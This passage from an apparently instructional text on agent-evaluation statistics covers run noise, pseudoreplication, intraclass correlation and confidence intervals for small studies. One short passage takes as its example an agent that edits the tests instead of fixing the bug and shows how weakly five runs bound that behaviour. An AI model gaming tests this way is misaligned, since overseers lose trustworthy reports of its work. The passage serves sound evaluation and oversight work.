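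The bound of 6.9 calls is loose because it rests on only four degrees of freedom. If there were no interaction, the best single estimate would be √5.75, or 2.4 calls. The bound assumes that runs vary equally on every task, but runs on a 40-call task probably vary more than runs on a 12-call task. If one task had nearly all the noise, its difference could happen to be close to the others and make the noise look small. The bound also misses noise shared by both runs of a task. If a slow server added six calls to both runs of task 4, the subtraction would remove them and they would be mistaken for a property of the task.

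The passes and failures give no useful bound. The differences between A and B on the five tasks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.3. In the noisiest case that fits the pass rates, the agent passes each task with probability 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B. The differences would have a variance of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, and five tasks are too few to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4.

Wang compared pairs of models question by question, using data from repeated runs, and found that run noise usually exceeded what this section calls interaction. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from interaction was typically less than half that from run noise. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on software problems, it was about a sixth. Conditions A and B also share a model, so most of the 11.5 may well be run noise.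 But Wang's data are all right-or-wrong scores, and tool calls have an obvious source of interaction, because an instruction to test adds more work on tasks with more to test.

### Tukey's test for one kind of interaction

With one result per cell, an experimenter can look for interaction by restricting the form the interaction may take. The statistician John Tukey published the best-known test of this kind in 1949. Franck and Osborne describe it as modeling the interaction in each cell as the product of the task effect, the condition effect and a single unknown number. Estimating that number uses one of the four residual degrees of freedom, leaving three for the error.

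With two conditions, the test checks whether B adds more calls on tasks that take more calls anyway. The five task effects, measured from the overall mean, are −13.5, 6, −9.5, 2 and 15. Multiplying each effect by the difference on that task and summing the products gives 81. The squared effects sum to 537.5, and 81/537.5 is about 0.15. So if one task takes ten more calls than another, B adds about 1.5 more calls on the longer task than on the shorter one.

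This pattern accounts for 6.10 of the residual sum of squares of 23. The remaining 16.90 has three degrees of freedom, so its mean square is 5.63. F is 6.10/5.63, or 1.08, on 1 and 3 degrees of freedom. It would have to exceed 10.1 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.37.

B may add the same number of calls to every task, or it may raise the number by 36% on every task, and the data give no reason to prefer either description. The observed figure of 0.15 lies almost exactly halfway between the 0 expected on average in the first case and the value of about 0.31 expected in the second. The two descriptions differ greatly for longer tasks. On a task that takes 100 calls under A, B would add 9 calls in the first case and 36 in the second.

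Tukey's test can also miss strong interactions of other kinds. Franck and Osborne analyse measurements of bacteria from four turkey-processing plants over five years. Two plants peaked in the third year and the other two in the fourth, so the effect of the year clearly seemed to depend on the plant. Tukey's test gave a p-value of 0.71, while a test designed to find two hidden groups of plants with different patterns gave 0.033.

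Tasks in an agent evaluation could easily fall into hidden groups. An instruction to test might help on every task with a bug that a quick test exposes and do nothing on the others, regardless of task length. But five tasks are too few to find such groups by searching. There are 15 ways to split them in two, and the split that stands out most separates task 3, which has a difference of only 4, from the other four. Its p-value is 0.086, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies that by 15, which takes it past 1.

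These tests are even less well supported for pass rates. Kubinger, Moder and Šimeček, who tried several of them on simulated pass/fail data, report that the existing tests were known only for normally distributed outcomes and fixed factors. Even a significant result would not isolate the run noise, because any interaction of a form other than the one tested would remain in the residual.

### Why 200 actions are not 200 trials

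A single run can contain hundreds of actions, but these are not a substitute for repeated runs. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on one long task under each of two conditions, A and B. Under A, 40 actions (20%) end in an error, and under B, 24 (12%) do. A standard test that treats the actions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). He defined it as testing for a treatment effect with an error term that doesn't suit the hypothesis. It usually happens when researchers take many samples from a single treated unit and count them as many units. Hurlbert found it in 27% of the 176 field experiments he surveyed, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

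In one of the paper's examples, half of a field happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other half 50, and a researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A test at the 5% level reports an effect 6% of the time with three samples from each half, 16% of the time with 30, and 88% of the time with 300. More samples make it more certain that the two halves differ, but the herbicide did not cause that difference. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the rate stays at 5%, however many plots there are.

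If the agent misread the bug in its third action under condition A, that misreading may have caused many of its later errors. A second run under A might have had a different error rate, such as 10%. Collecting more actions from the same two runs would give stronger evidence that those runs differ, but two runs under the same condition would also differ, so this would not show that the condition caused the difference.

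Statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of a mean grows because the observations come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of actions in a run, and ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same run. ρ is again an intraclass correlation, now the share of the variance among actions that lies between repeated runs of the same cell. The 200 actions count as 200 independent observations if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. Miller describes the standard error for grouped questions as a sliding scale between the same two extremes.

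Very small correlations matter when m is large. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 10.95, so 200 actions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Even with ρ at 0.01, the design effect is 2.99, and the p-value for the difference in errors rises from 0.03 to about 0.20.

The experimenter can't calculate ρ from this study, because it depends on how much the error rate varies between runs in the same cell, and each cell has only one run. With that run as the only group, the ordinary formula for grouped data gives a misleading standard error of exactly zero, because it adds up the deviations of the actions from the run's own mean, which always cancel. Comparing runs on different tasks doesn't help either, since the tasks may have different error rates. The experimenter could measure how strongly neighbouring actions within the run resemble each other, but this would miss anything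 that affects the whole run, such as an early misreading of the bug.

Schank disputes Hurlbert's diagnosis in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that it rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and independence. But the beetle figures follow from simple probability, and anyone who counts actions as trials has to give a reason to think ρ is almost zero.

Hurlbert objected to statistical tests that make experiments with a single unit per treatment look more rigorous than they are. He did not object to the experiments themselves, which are sometimes the only option. He advised reducing each unit to one number, such as the mean of its samples, before testing anything. For agents, that means one error rate or one count of tool calls per run. Recording all 200 actions is still worthwhile because it measures that run's error rate more precisely. The tool-call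 comparison in the invented study already follows this advice because it analyzes five differences rather than the agent's 295 individual calls.

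## How much agents differ between identical runs

A second run of the invented study would probably give different numbers, but its ten results aren't enough to estimate how different. Several teams have measured this variation in real agents by repeating identical runs, and a short calculation adapts their figures to a study with five tasks.

### Ten rounds of 500 coding tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested six agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects with automated tests to check each fix. The agents paired each of three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with each of two harnesses. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times at its model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 12 setups and 60,000 runs.

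Across rounds of 500 tasks, the pass rate had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of about 1.5. The best and worst of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A single round of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, run with the R2E-Gym harness, could have produced a pass rate anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of rounds (ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average), so the standard deviation is the better figure to use elsewhere.

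The standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only ten numbers. The 95% interval around an estimate of 1.5 extends from about 1.0 to 2.7, so some of the differences between setups may be due to chance.

### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable. The standard deviation stayed the same for two of the six agents and rose for the other four, though none of the increases is large enough to rule out chance. Temperature zero did change how well some agents worked. With the simpler harness, nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and only 20.4% at zero. An experimenter who sets the temperature to zero to get rid of noise may keep the noise and test a worse agent.

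In Wang's data on single answers, lowering the temperature reduced the variance between runs and increased the variance between questions. An agent's run is much longer than a single answer, so small numerical differences have many more chances to change a token. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the run.

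Bjarnason and colleagues describe one such split on a task about Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the agent assumed which file was the right one and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

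Early splits between identical runs are so common that they can't explain much about differing results on their own. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym gave the same result in all five attempts on about 63% of tasks, although its runs presumably split early on those too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* makes the same point about single answers, noting that replacing "the" with "that" need not make a correct answer wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have longer to build up. That is plausible, but they don't test it by comparing short tasks with long ones.

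Closed models vary at temperature zero too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service conversations from τ-bench. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some of the five runs. The models tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

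Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task. An agent that fails every task in every run therefore gets the maximum score of 1. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task. Part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more consistently. With only five runs, the score also overstates the consistency of the noisiest agents. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.5 should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

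### From 500 tasks to five

The appendix to Wang's paper gives the rule for changing scale. The run-to-run variance of an average over N tasks is the average run-to-run variance of a single task, divided by N. Starting from 1.5 points over 500 tasks:

- The variance of the pass rate is 0.015² = 0.000225.
- The average variance of one task's result is 500 × 0.000225 = 0.1125.
- The variance of the pass rate over five such tasks is 0.1125/5 = 0.0225.
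- The standard deviation is √0.0225 = 0.15, or 15 points.

A difference between two conditions includes the noise of both, so its variance is 0.045 and its standard deviation is about 21 points. The full range of standard deviations, 0.7 to 1.8 points, becomes 7 to 18 points for one condition and 10 to 25 for a difference. With five tasks, each task is worth 20 points, so it would not be unusual for a rerun to pass one more or one fewer task.

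These figures describe reruns of the same five tasks. Five new tasks would add the differences between tasks.

The conversion assumes that the five tasks are, on average, as unpredictable as the 500. Even five tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified might not be, because results vary more between runs on some tasks than on others. With DeepSWE-preview and R2E-Gym, about one in ten such draws would contain no task that gave mixed results in five attempts. Five hand-picked tasks could differ even further from the 500, by being either more or less unpredictable.

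It also assumes that, within a round, luck on one task is independent of luck on another. The published results can be used to check this. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% gave mixed results. If a task has success probability p and run-to-run variance v = p(1 − p), five independent runs give mixed results with probability 5v(1 − v). For this to average 0.374 over the tasks, the average v must lie between 0.081 and 0.100, however the probabilities are distributed. If the tasks are independent, the solve rate in a round of 500 tasks should therefore have a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points, and the observed figure was 1.5. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed figure was 1.1.

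So there is no sign of luck that affected whole rounds, although ten rounds would not reveal a small amount of it.

Other agents do have good and bad rounds. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) reports ten rounds of 60 tasks with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in its worst configuration. Nine rounds scored almost zero and the mean was 0.034, so the tenth must have scored about 0.34. Sixty independent tasks would practically never produce that pattern. The standard deviation across rounds was 0.109, which the conversion would turn into 0.38 for five tasks. The true five-task figure is probably not much above 0.11, because whatever went wrong affected all the tasks in a round together and so didn't average out over the 60.

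The figure of 21 points for the difference between conditions also depends on the noise under A and B being equal and independent. The noise may well be unequal if the conditions use different models, and it may be correlated if the runs share a slow server.

### Runs that don't finish

Whether the agent finishes at all is one of the larger differences between runs, and a pass rate doesn't show it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA folds. On each task, the agent could use a specialist model published by other scientists. They varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, the instructions to verify its answer, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. This gave 432 cells per task, and they ran each cell five times.

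In 42% of the cells, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but ran out of time in others. The share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. The time limits were tight, at 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and up to eight agents ran at once on a shared model server, so some of the variation may come from the server rather than the agent's decisions. This variation would probably be smaller in a study with generous limits.

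Scores also varied between identical runs. In pooled data from the three tasks on which the specialist model beats the agent's own language model, repeating the same configuration accounted for 60.6% of the variance in scores among all completed runs. Among runs counted as genuine attempts, meaning that they beat a trivial answer by a set margin, the share was 53.9%.

Choosing runs by their outcome can bias these shares, as Wiedmann and colleagues acknowledge, and the direction of the bias varies. On RNA folding, excluding failed attempts raised the share due to repetition from 54% to 65%. Neither figure includes runs that never finished, because they have no score. Counting them as failures could change the shares considerably.

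The remaining 46.1% is an intraclass correlation (ICC) for differences between configurations within a task, whereas most ICCs for agents are for differences between tasks. Its size depends on how much the configurations differ. Some of these agents received a full recipe for the task and others received no help, a far bigger contrast than one extra line of instructions. On the astronomy questions, where nearly all the agents relied on the same specialist model, configurations explained only 7% of the variance among genuine attempts.

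One of the five factors tested, the instruction to verify the answer, is very close to condition B in the invented study. It ranged from no instruction at all to an order not to submit without convincing verification. Changing it moved the average score by only 0.08 to 0.13 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. On the same scale, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the average of five such differences has one of 0.63, so an effect that small would be undetectable in a study with five tasks and one trial per cell. These were data-analysis tasks with Qwen models, though, and telling an agent to test its code may matter more when the task is to fix a bug.

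### What the ICC measures

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GAIA questions 64 times each, using GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. The ICC between questions ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They interpret a higher ICC as greater consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest level, where GPT-5's ICC was 0.629.

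But the ICC is a ratio, so it can rise even when the noise rises too. GPT-4o passed only 6.6% of the hardest questions, so its results had little room to vary. The published variances and ICCs imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.044 per question for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. If someone reran five of these questions, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 9 points for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's score would be less repeatable despite its higher ICC.

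The ICC also falls when tasks are similar to one another, even if the agent is consistent. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested four configurations of voice agents on 213 scenarios with five trials each. The variance between trials exceeded the variance between scenarios on all nine metrics, and the ICC ranged from near zero to 0.31. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 for models that answered programming problems without tools. Voice agents may vary more between runs than code-writing models, their scenarios may be more alike, or both.

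*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) splits the variance across many benchmarks, models and harnesses. Tasks within a benchmark account for about 33% of it, and about 24% is left over, which would include run noise and possibly interactions.

Two of Mustahsan and colleagues' formulas cause problems in small studies. One treats repeated answers as independent, so 64 answers to each of 53 questions count as 3,392 separate results. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, this gives a 95% interval of ±1.4 points. Their results table has ±8.7, which matches a calculation from the 53 question averages, so the published intervals seem sound. The formula's interval is about six times too narrow for a claim about new questions and about one and a half times too wide for a claim about those 53.

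The other formula estimates the variance between tasks from the spread of the task averages. An average over T trials still contains 1/T of the run noise, so the formula counts that noise as a difference between tasks. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the reported ICC falls steadily from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64, which the paper calls regression to the mean. The leftover noise alone would produce a fall from about 0.48 to 0.30. For GPT-5 on the easiest level, it would produce an ICC of 0.80 with two trials, and the reported value is 0.797. Wang's correction for small numbers of runs subtracts this noise. Without it, a study with two or three trials per task will make an agent look steadier than it is.

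#### Noise from the scorer

Their run noise also includes variation from sources other than the agent's choices. They counted an answer as wrong if it took more than two minutes, and they used a language model as the judge without testing whether it gave the same verdict when it judged the same answer twice.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured the two sources separately for agents that work with images. Over three complete reruns, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored one fixed set of recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. The judge could therefore account for most of the apparent noise, but three repeats are too few to be sure. A standard deviation estimated from three numbers could easily be twice or half the true value, which is probably why Kimi 2.6's was higher when the same runs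 were judged again than when everything was rerun.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code three times on 26 engineering tasks and uses a version of the ICC that first removes differences between whole rounds. If every score dropped by the same amount one day, that ICC would not fall, but the drop would distort a comparison between two conditions run on different days.

### More variation than coin tosses

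If an agent passes a task with a fixed probability and its runs are independent, the number of passes in repeated runs of that task follows a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially with agents, which is called overdispersion.

One study used a Rasch model, which gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty and predicts the chance of success from the two. On AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and Toolathlon (a benchmark for agents), the model fitted much better with an added parameter for extra variation. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern in repeated attempts to detect security flaws, describing the attempts as more correlated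 than binomial sampling allows.

This seems to contradict the coding results, where scores varied less than they would if an agent had the same chance of success on every task. With a 34.4% chance on each of 500 tasks, the score of DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.5. The results differ because the two comparisons hold different things fixed.

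The improved fit from allowing for overdispersion in a Rasch model does not show what causes the overdispersion. One possible cause is an interaction between agent and task that the model omits. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of passing a task, but the agent always passes because it handles the software library involved well. Five passes out of five are more uniform than a 50% chance would usually produce, so they add to the overdispersion even though the agent's results never vary. If such interactions are the main cause, the standard methods understate the uncertainty about new tasks, while reruns of the old tasks would vary less than the model suggests. Pass probabilities that change from day to day would also produce overdispersion, but in that case reruns would vary more.

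### The studies on one scale

*ContractBench* (2026) tested 25 models, with three runs per task, on tasks in which information can go out of date while the agent works. All three runs had the same result in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task. *ContractBench* calls these combinations perfectly deterministic, which is too strong, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing would also give three identical results 73% of the time. Most of the variation came from eight tasks in which timing matters.

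*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran three models on database tasks. Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 of them in every run, failed 28 every time, and had mixed results on 7. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 had mixed results on 21 or 22.

Three independent runs of a task with variance v have mixed results with probability 3v, so dividing the share of mixed results by three gives the average variance. The formula above applies to five runs. The table converts each study's result to the standard deviation, across reruns, of a success rate over five similar tasks. This standard deviation is at most 22 points, which occurs when an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

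| Study | Outcome | Runs per cell | Standard deviation over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Fixing software issues | 10 | 7 to 18 points, median 15 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Finishing a science task in time | 5 | 9 to 20 points |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Answering GAIA questions | 64 | 9 to 14 points |
| *ContractBench* | Handling information that expires | 3 | about 9 points |
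| *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* | Database tasks | 3 | 7 to 12 points |

Run-to-run variance depends on the model. On the same database tasks, GPT-4o had about three times the variance of Sonnet 4.5. Variance also depends on how many of the tasks the agent already passes reliably. If an agent passes 95% of a kind of task, its score on five of them can't have a standard deviation above 10 percentage points, so better agents will vary less between runs on old benchmarks.

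That may not help much when someone chooses five tasks by hand. An experimenter who wants to see a difference between A and B will avoid tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. The remaining tasks could go either way, and they have the most run noise. For such a set, a figure near the top of the table is more realistic than the median of a large benchmark. This is one reason to be careful about using any of these numbers in place of repeated runs.

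### Tokens and tool calls

None of this applies to counts, such as the tool calls in the invented study, because counts have no upper limit and can still vary when the agent always passes. Token data give some idea of how noisy counts are. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* reports that, among ten trials of the same task on the same code, the highest input-token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. A 10% difference between conditions on a single task could therefore easily be noise. In that paper, the differences between conditions on individual tasks ranged from −47% to +44%, with a median of −4.5%.

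*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that, on coding problems, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the least expensive. The two ratios are more consistent than they look, because the gap between the highest and lowest run tends to be wider among ten runs than among four. If token use is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, both ratios correspond to a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 30%.

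Other measures of the same runs can vary much less. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 19 short office tasks and described a pattern in which two runs call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. Even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues found that the order varied on their longer tasks, so it may be steady only on short ones.

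The average run in the invented study took 29.5 tool calls, and 30% of that is about 9. The five differences between A and B imply that the run-to-run standard deviation is at most about 6.9 calls. Tokens probably vary more than calls do, because each call usually resends the earlier conversation to the model. Still, the invented agent looks steadier than the real ones. Differences from a real agent would probably be less regular than 8, 11, 4, 13 and 9.

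## What five results say about a single success rate

Exact calculation is possible even with five results because a task can only end in a pass or a failure, whereas the number of tool calls has no fixed upper limit. If an agent would pass a share θ of tasks like these, θ alone determines the probability of each possible number of passes out of five. An analyst can work backwards from B's four passes to the values of θ that could reasonably have produced them.

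The table shows 95% intervals from four common methods, for the two conditions in the invented study and for the two most extreme results, 0/5 and 5/5.

| Method | A: 2 of 5 | B: 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.03 to 0.83 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 1 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.05 to 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 1 | 0 to 0.52 |
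| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.12 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.996 | 0.004 to 0.46 |

Every interval for A and for B includes 0.5, so these results don't show that the agent passes most tasks of this kind under B, where it passed four of five, or that it fails most of them under A, where it passed two of five.

### How the four methods work

The normal-approximation interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For pass/fail results the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which for B is √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or 0.179. (Dividing by n − 1, as for the tool calls, gives 0.2 and a slightly wider interval.) The upper limit of 1.15 is impossible because a success rate can't exceed 1. The method assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve and calculates the standard error as if the true rate were exactly 0.8, and neither assumption is a good approximation with five tasks.

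A common correction for small samples replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, 2.78 for five results. With a standard error of 0.2, B's interval then runs from 0.24 to 1.36. This interval is wider than the range from 0 to 1, which always contains the true rate, even without data. For the same reason, Bowyer and colleagues reject t-based intervals for comparing two models.

Wilson's method, from 1927, tries out each possible value of θ and uses the standard error that would apply if that value were true. If θ were 0.40, the standard error would be 0.219, and the observed 0.8 would be 1.83 standard errors away, so 0.40 stays in the interval. If θ were 0.35, the observed rate would be 2.11 standard errors away, which is too far. The values that stay in are those between

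[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the result as adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes and half failures. B's interval is therefore centred on (4 + 1.92)/(5 + 3.84), or 0.67. With hundreds of tasks the imaginary results hardly matter, but here they are 43% of the total.

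The Clopper-Pearson interval also tests each value of θ, but with exact probabilities. Its lower limit for B is the rate at which four or more passes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 5θ⁴(1 − θ) + θ⁵ = 0.025 gives 0.284. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer passes would happen 2.5% of the time, and solving 1 − θ⁵ = 0.025 gives 0.995. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. With five tasks the coverage is at least 97.5%, because no true rate can lie below the interval for one result and above it for another.

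Wilson's narrower interval does not have that guarantee. If the true rate is 97%, the agent fails at least one of the five tasks in 14% of studies. Wilson's upper limit in those studies is at most 96%, so the interval misses the true rate and coverage is only 86%. Coverage averaged over all possible rates is close to 95%.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the study. A uniform prior makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After four passes and one failure, the updated distribution is Beta(5, 2), and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike the other three intervals, this one has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided one accepts the prior. The distribution's mean is 5/7, or 0.71, which is the success rate we would get by adding one pass and one failure to the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform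 prior so that the results, rather than earlier beliefs about the model, determine the interval. More informative priors, including hierarchical ones that link tasks, can give narrower intervals but need more justification.

For B, the last three methods all give wide intervals, which matters more than the choice between them. The exact interval is the safest choice when someone will rely on the limit itself, for example to claim that the agent fails no more than half the time.

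### What they assume about the five tasks

All four methods treat the five results as independent trials with the same chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, but if the five tasks are a random sample and each is run once, the results are still independent and each has the same chance θ of success. The intervals then apply to the success rate across the population of tasks that the five were drawn from.

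If the runs are independent, the exact interval is still valid for the five fixed tasks, but it may be much too wide. Even for an agent that passes the same four tasks every time, the interval is 0.28 to 0.99.

The intervals are too narrow if the results are positively correlated. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials of one condition shared a game and a prompt, and intervals that allowed for this were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's. Anglin adjusts Wilson's formula by replacing n with an effective sample size, the number of results divided by the design effect. If the five coding tasks came from one repository and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The effective sample size would be 5 / 3 = 1.67, and B's interval would widen to 0.20–0.98. The correlation can't be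 estimated from the study's results, because they cover only one such group of tasks.

### Five passes, or none

The normal approximation fails when an agent passes all five tasks. The observed rate is 1, so the standard error is √(1 × 0/5) = 0 and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals for some models on a 20-question benchmark in which an agent types out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. Other models' intervals extended below 0 or above 1.

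After five passes in five tasks, the exact lower limit on the success rate is the rate θ at which five passes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving θ⁵ = 0.025 gives θ ≈ 0.48. An agent that passes only half of such tasks has about a 3% chance of passing all five.

If all five tasks fail, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.52. An experimenter who decided before seeing the results that only an upper limit mattered can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives (1 − θ)⁵ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.45.

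These figures are especially important when the outcome is something the agent shouldn't do, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the bug. If the agent does this once in five runs, and the transcript confirms it, that proves the agent can do it, without random sampling or a standard error. But one occurrence in five runs is weak evidence of how often the agent does it, since the exact interval starts at 0.005, or one run in 200.

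Five runs without the behaviour prove much less, and are weak evidence that the agent won't edit the tests in later runs. If the agent edits the tests in 40% of runs, five clean runs still happen 8% of the time. If it does so in 20% of runs, they happen 33% of the time. Lowering the one-sided limit to 5% would take 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

If the scorer was right, the pass on task 2 under B proves that the agent can solve the task with the extra instruction, but the failure under A doesn't prove that it can't solve it with plain instructions. One failure in one run gives an exact interval from 0 to 0.975 for that cell's success rate.

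A benchmark score can also measure whether an agent ever succeeds at a task. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 40% chance, pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show how poorly this can measure ability. They recorded one successful sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each task that a leading model had solved, then replayed the recordings with a script that never looked at the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data and appearance of its apps, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. They also prove that the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k if the environment is deterministic. Someone deciding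 whether to rely on an agent usually needs the success rate of a single attempt, which pass@k overstates.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times.

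With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The other figures in the table below, including the row for five tasks, are calculated directly from the design. When all true rates are equally likely, every number of passes from 0 to N is also equally likely, so a fraction 2/(N + 1) of data sets have all passes or all failures. In those data sets, the normal interval has zero width and always misses the true rate.

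| Tasks | Data sets with all passes or all failures | Coverage of the 95% normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% |
| 30 | 6% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 92.5% |

These uniform results cause most of the failure at small sizes. Wilson's interval covers the true rate about 96% of the time with either three or five tasks. The Bayesian interval covers it exactly 95% of the time at every size, but this is because the simulation draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions. When the true rates clustered around 83%, for instance, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is a safer mistake than being too narrow.

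The normal approximation does even worse when agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail. D'Oro and colleagues based a simulation on their tests of three leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In those tests, the model failed every run in about 68% of configurations and passed every run in the other 32%. In the simulation, with three runs per configuration, the normal interval covered the true rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval covered it about 95% of the time.

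Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found a similar gap in larger samples. The simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, more than half of them within ten points of either end. The normal approximation covered the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, while Wilson's interval stayed close to 95%. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible default for a tool that chooses methods automatically, but the exact interval is also valid for five results, and its width reflects how little they can show.

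#### Miller's case for the normal approximation

Miller recommends reporting the standard error and using 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average as a 95% confidence interval. Bowyer and colleagues criticize this method. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual results. The method is easy to calculate, works for partial scores as well as for passes and failures, and extends to related questions and to comparisons between models. Wilson's formula needs modification to handle partial scores, related questions or comparisons.

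But Miller's argument applies to evaluations with "a large number of questions", and a worked example suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples. At 1,000 tasks and an 80% pass rate, the normal interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and Wilson's is 77.4% to 82.4%, so the choice between them is unimportant. At 100 tasks, the two intervals' limits differ by about one percentage point.

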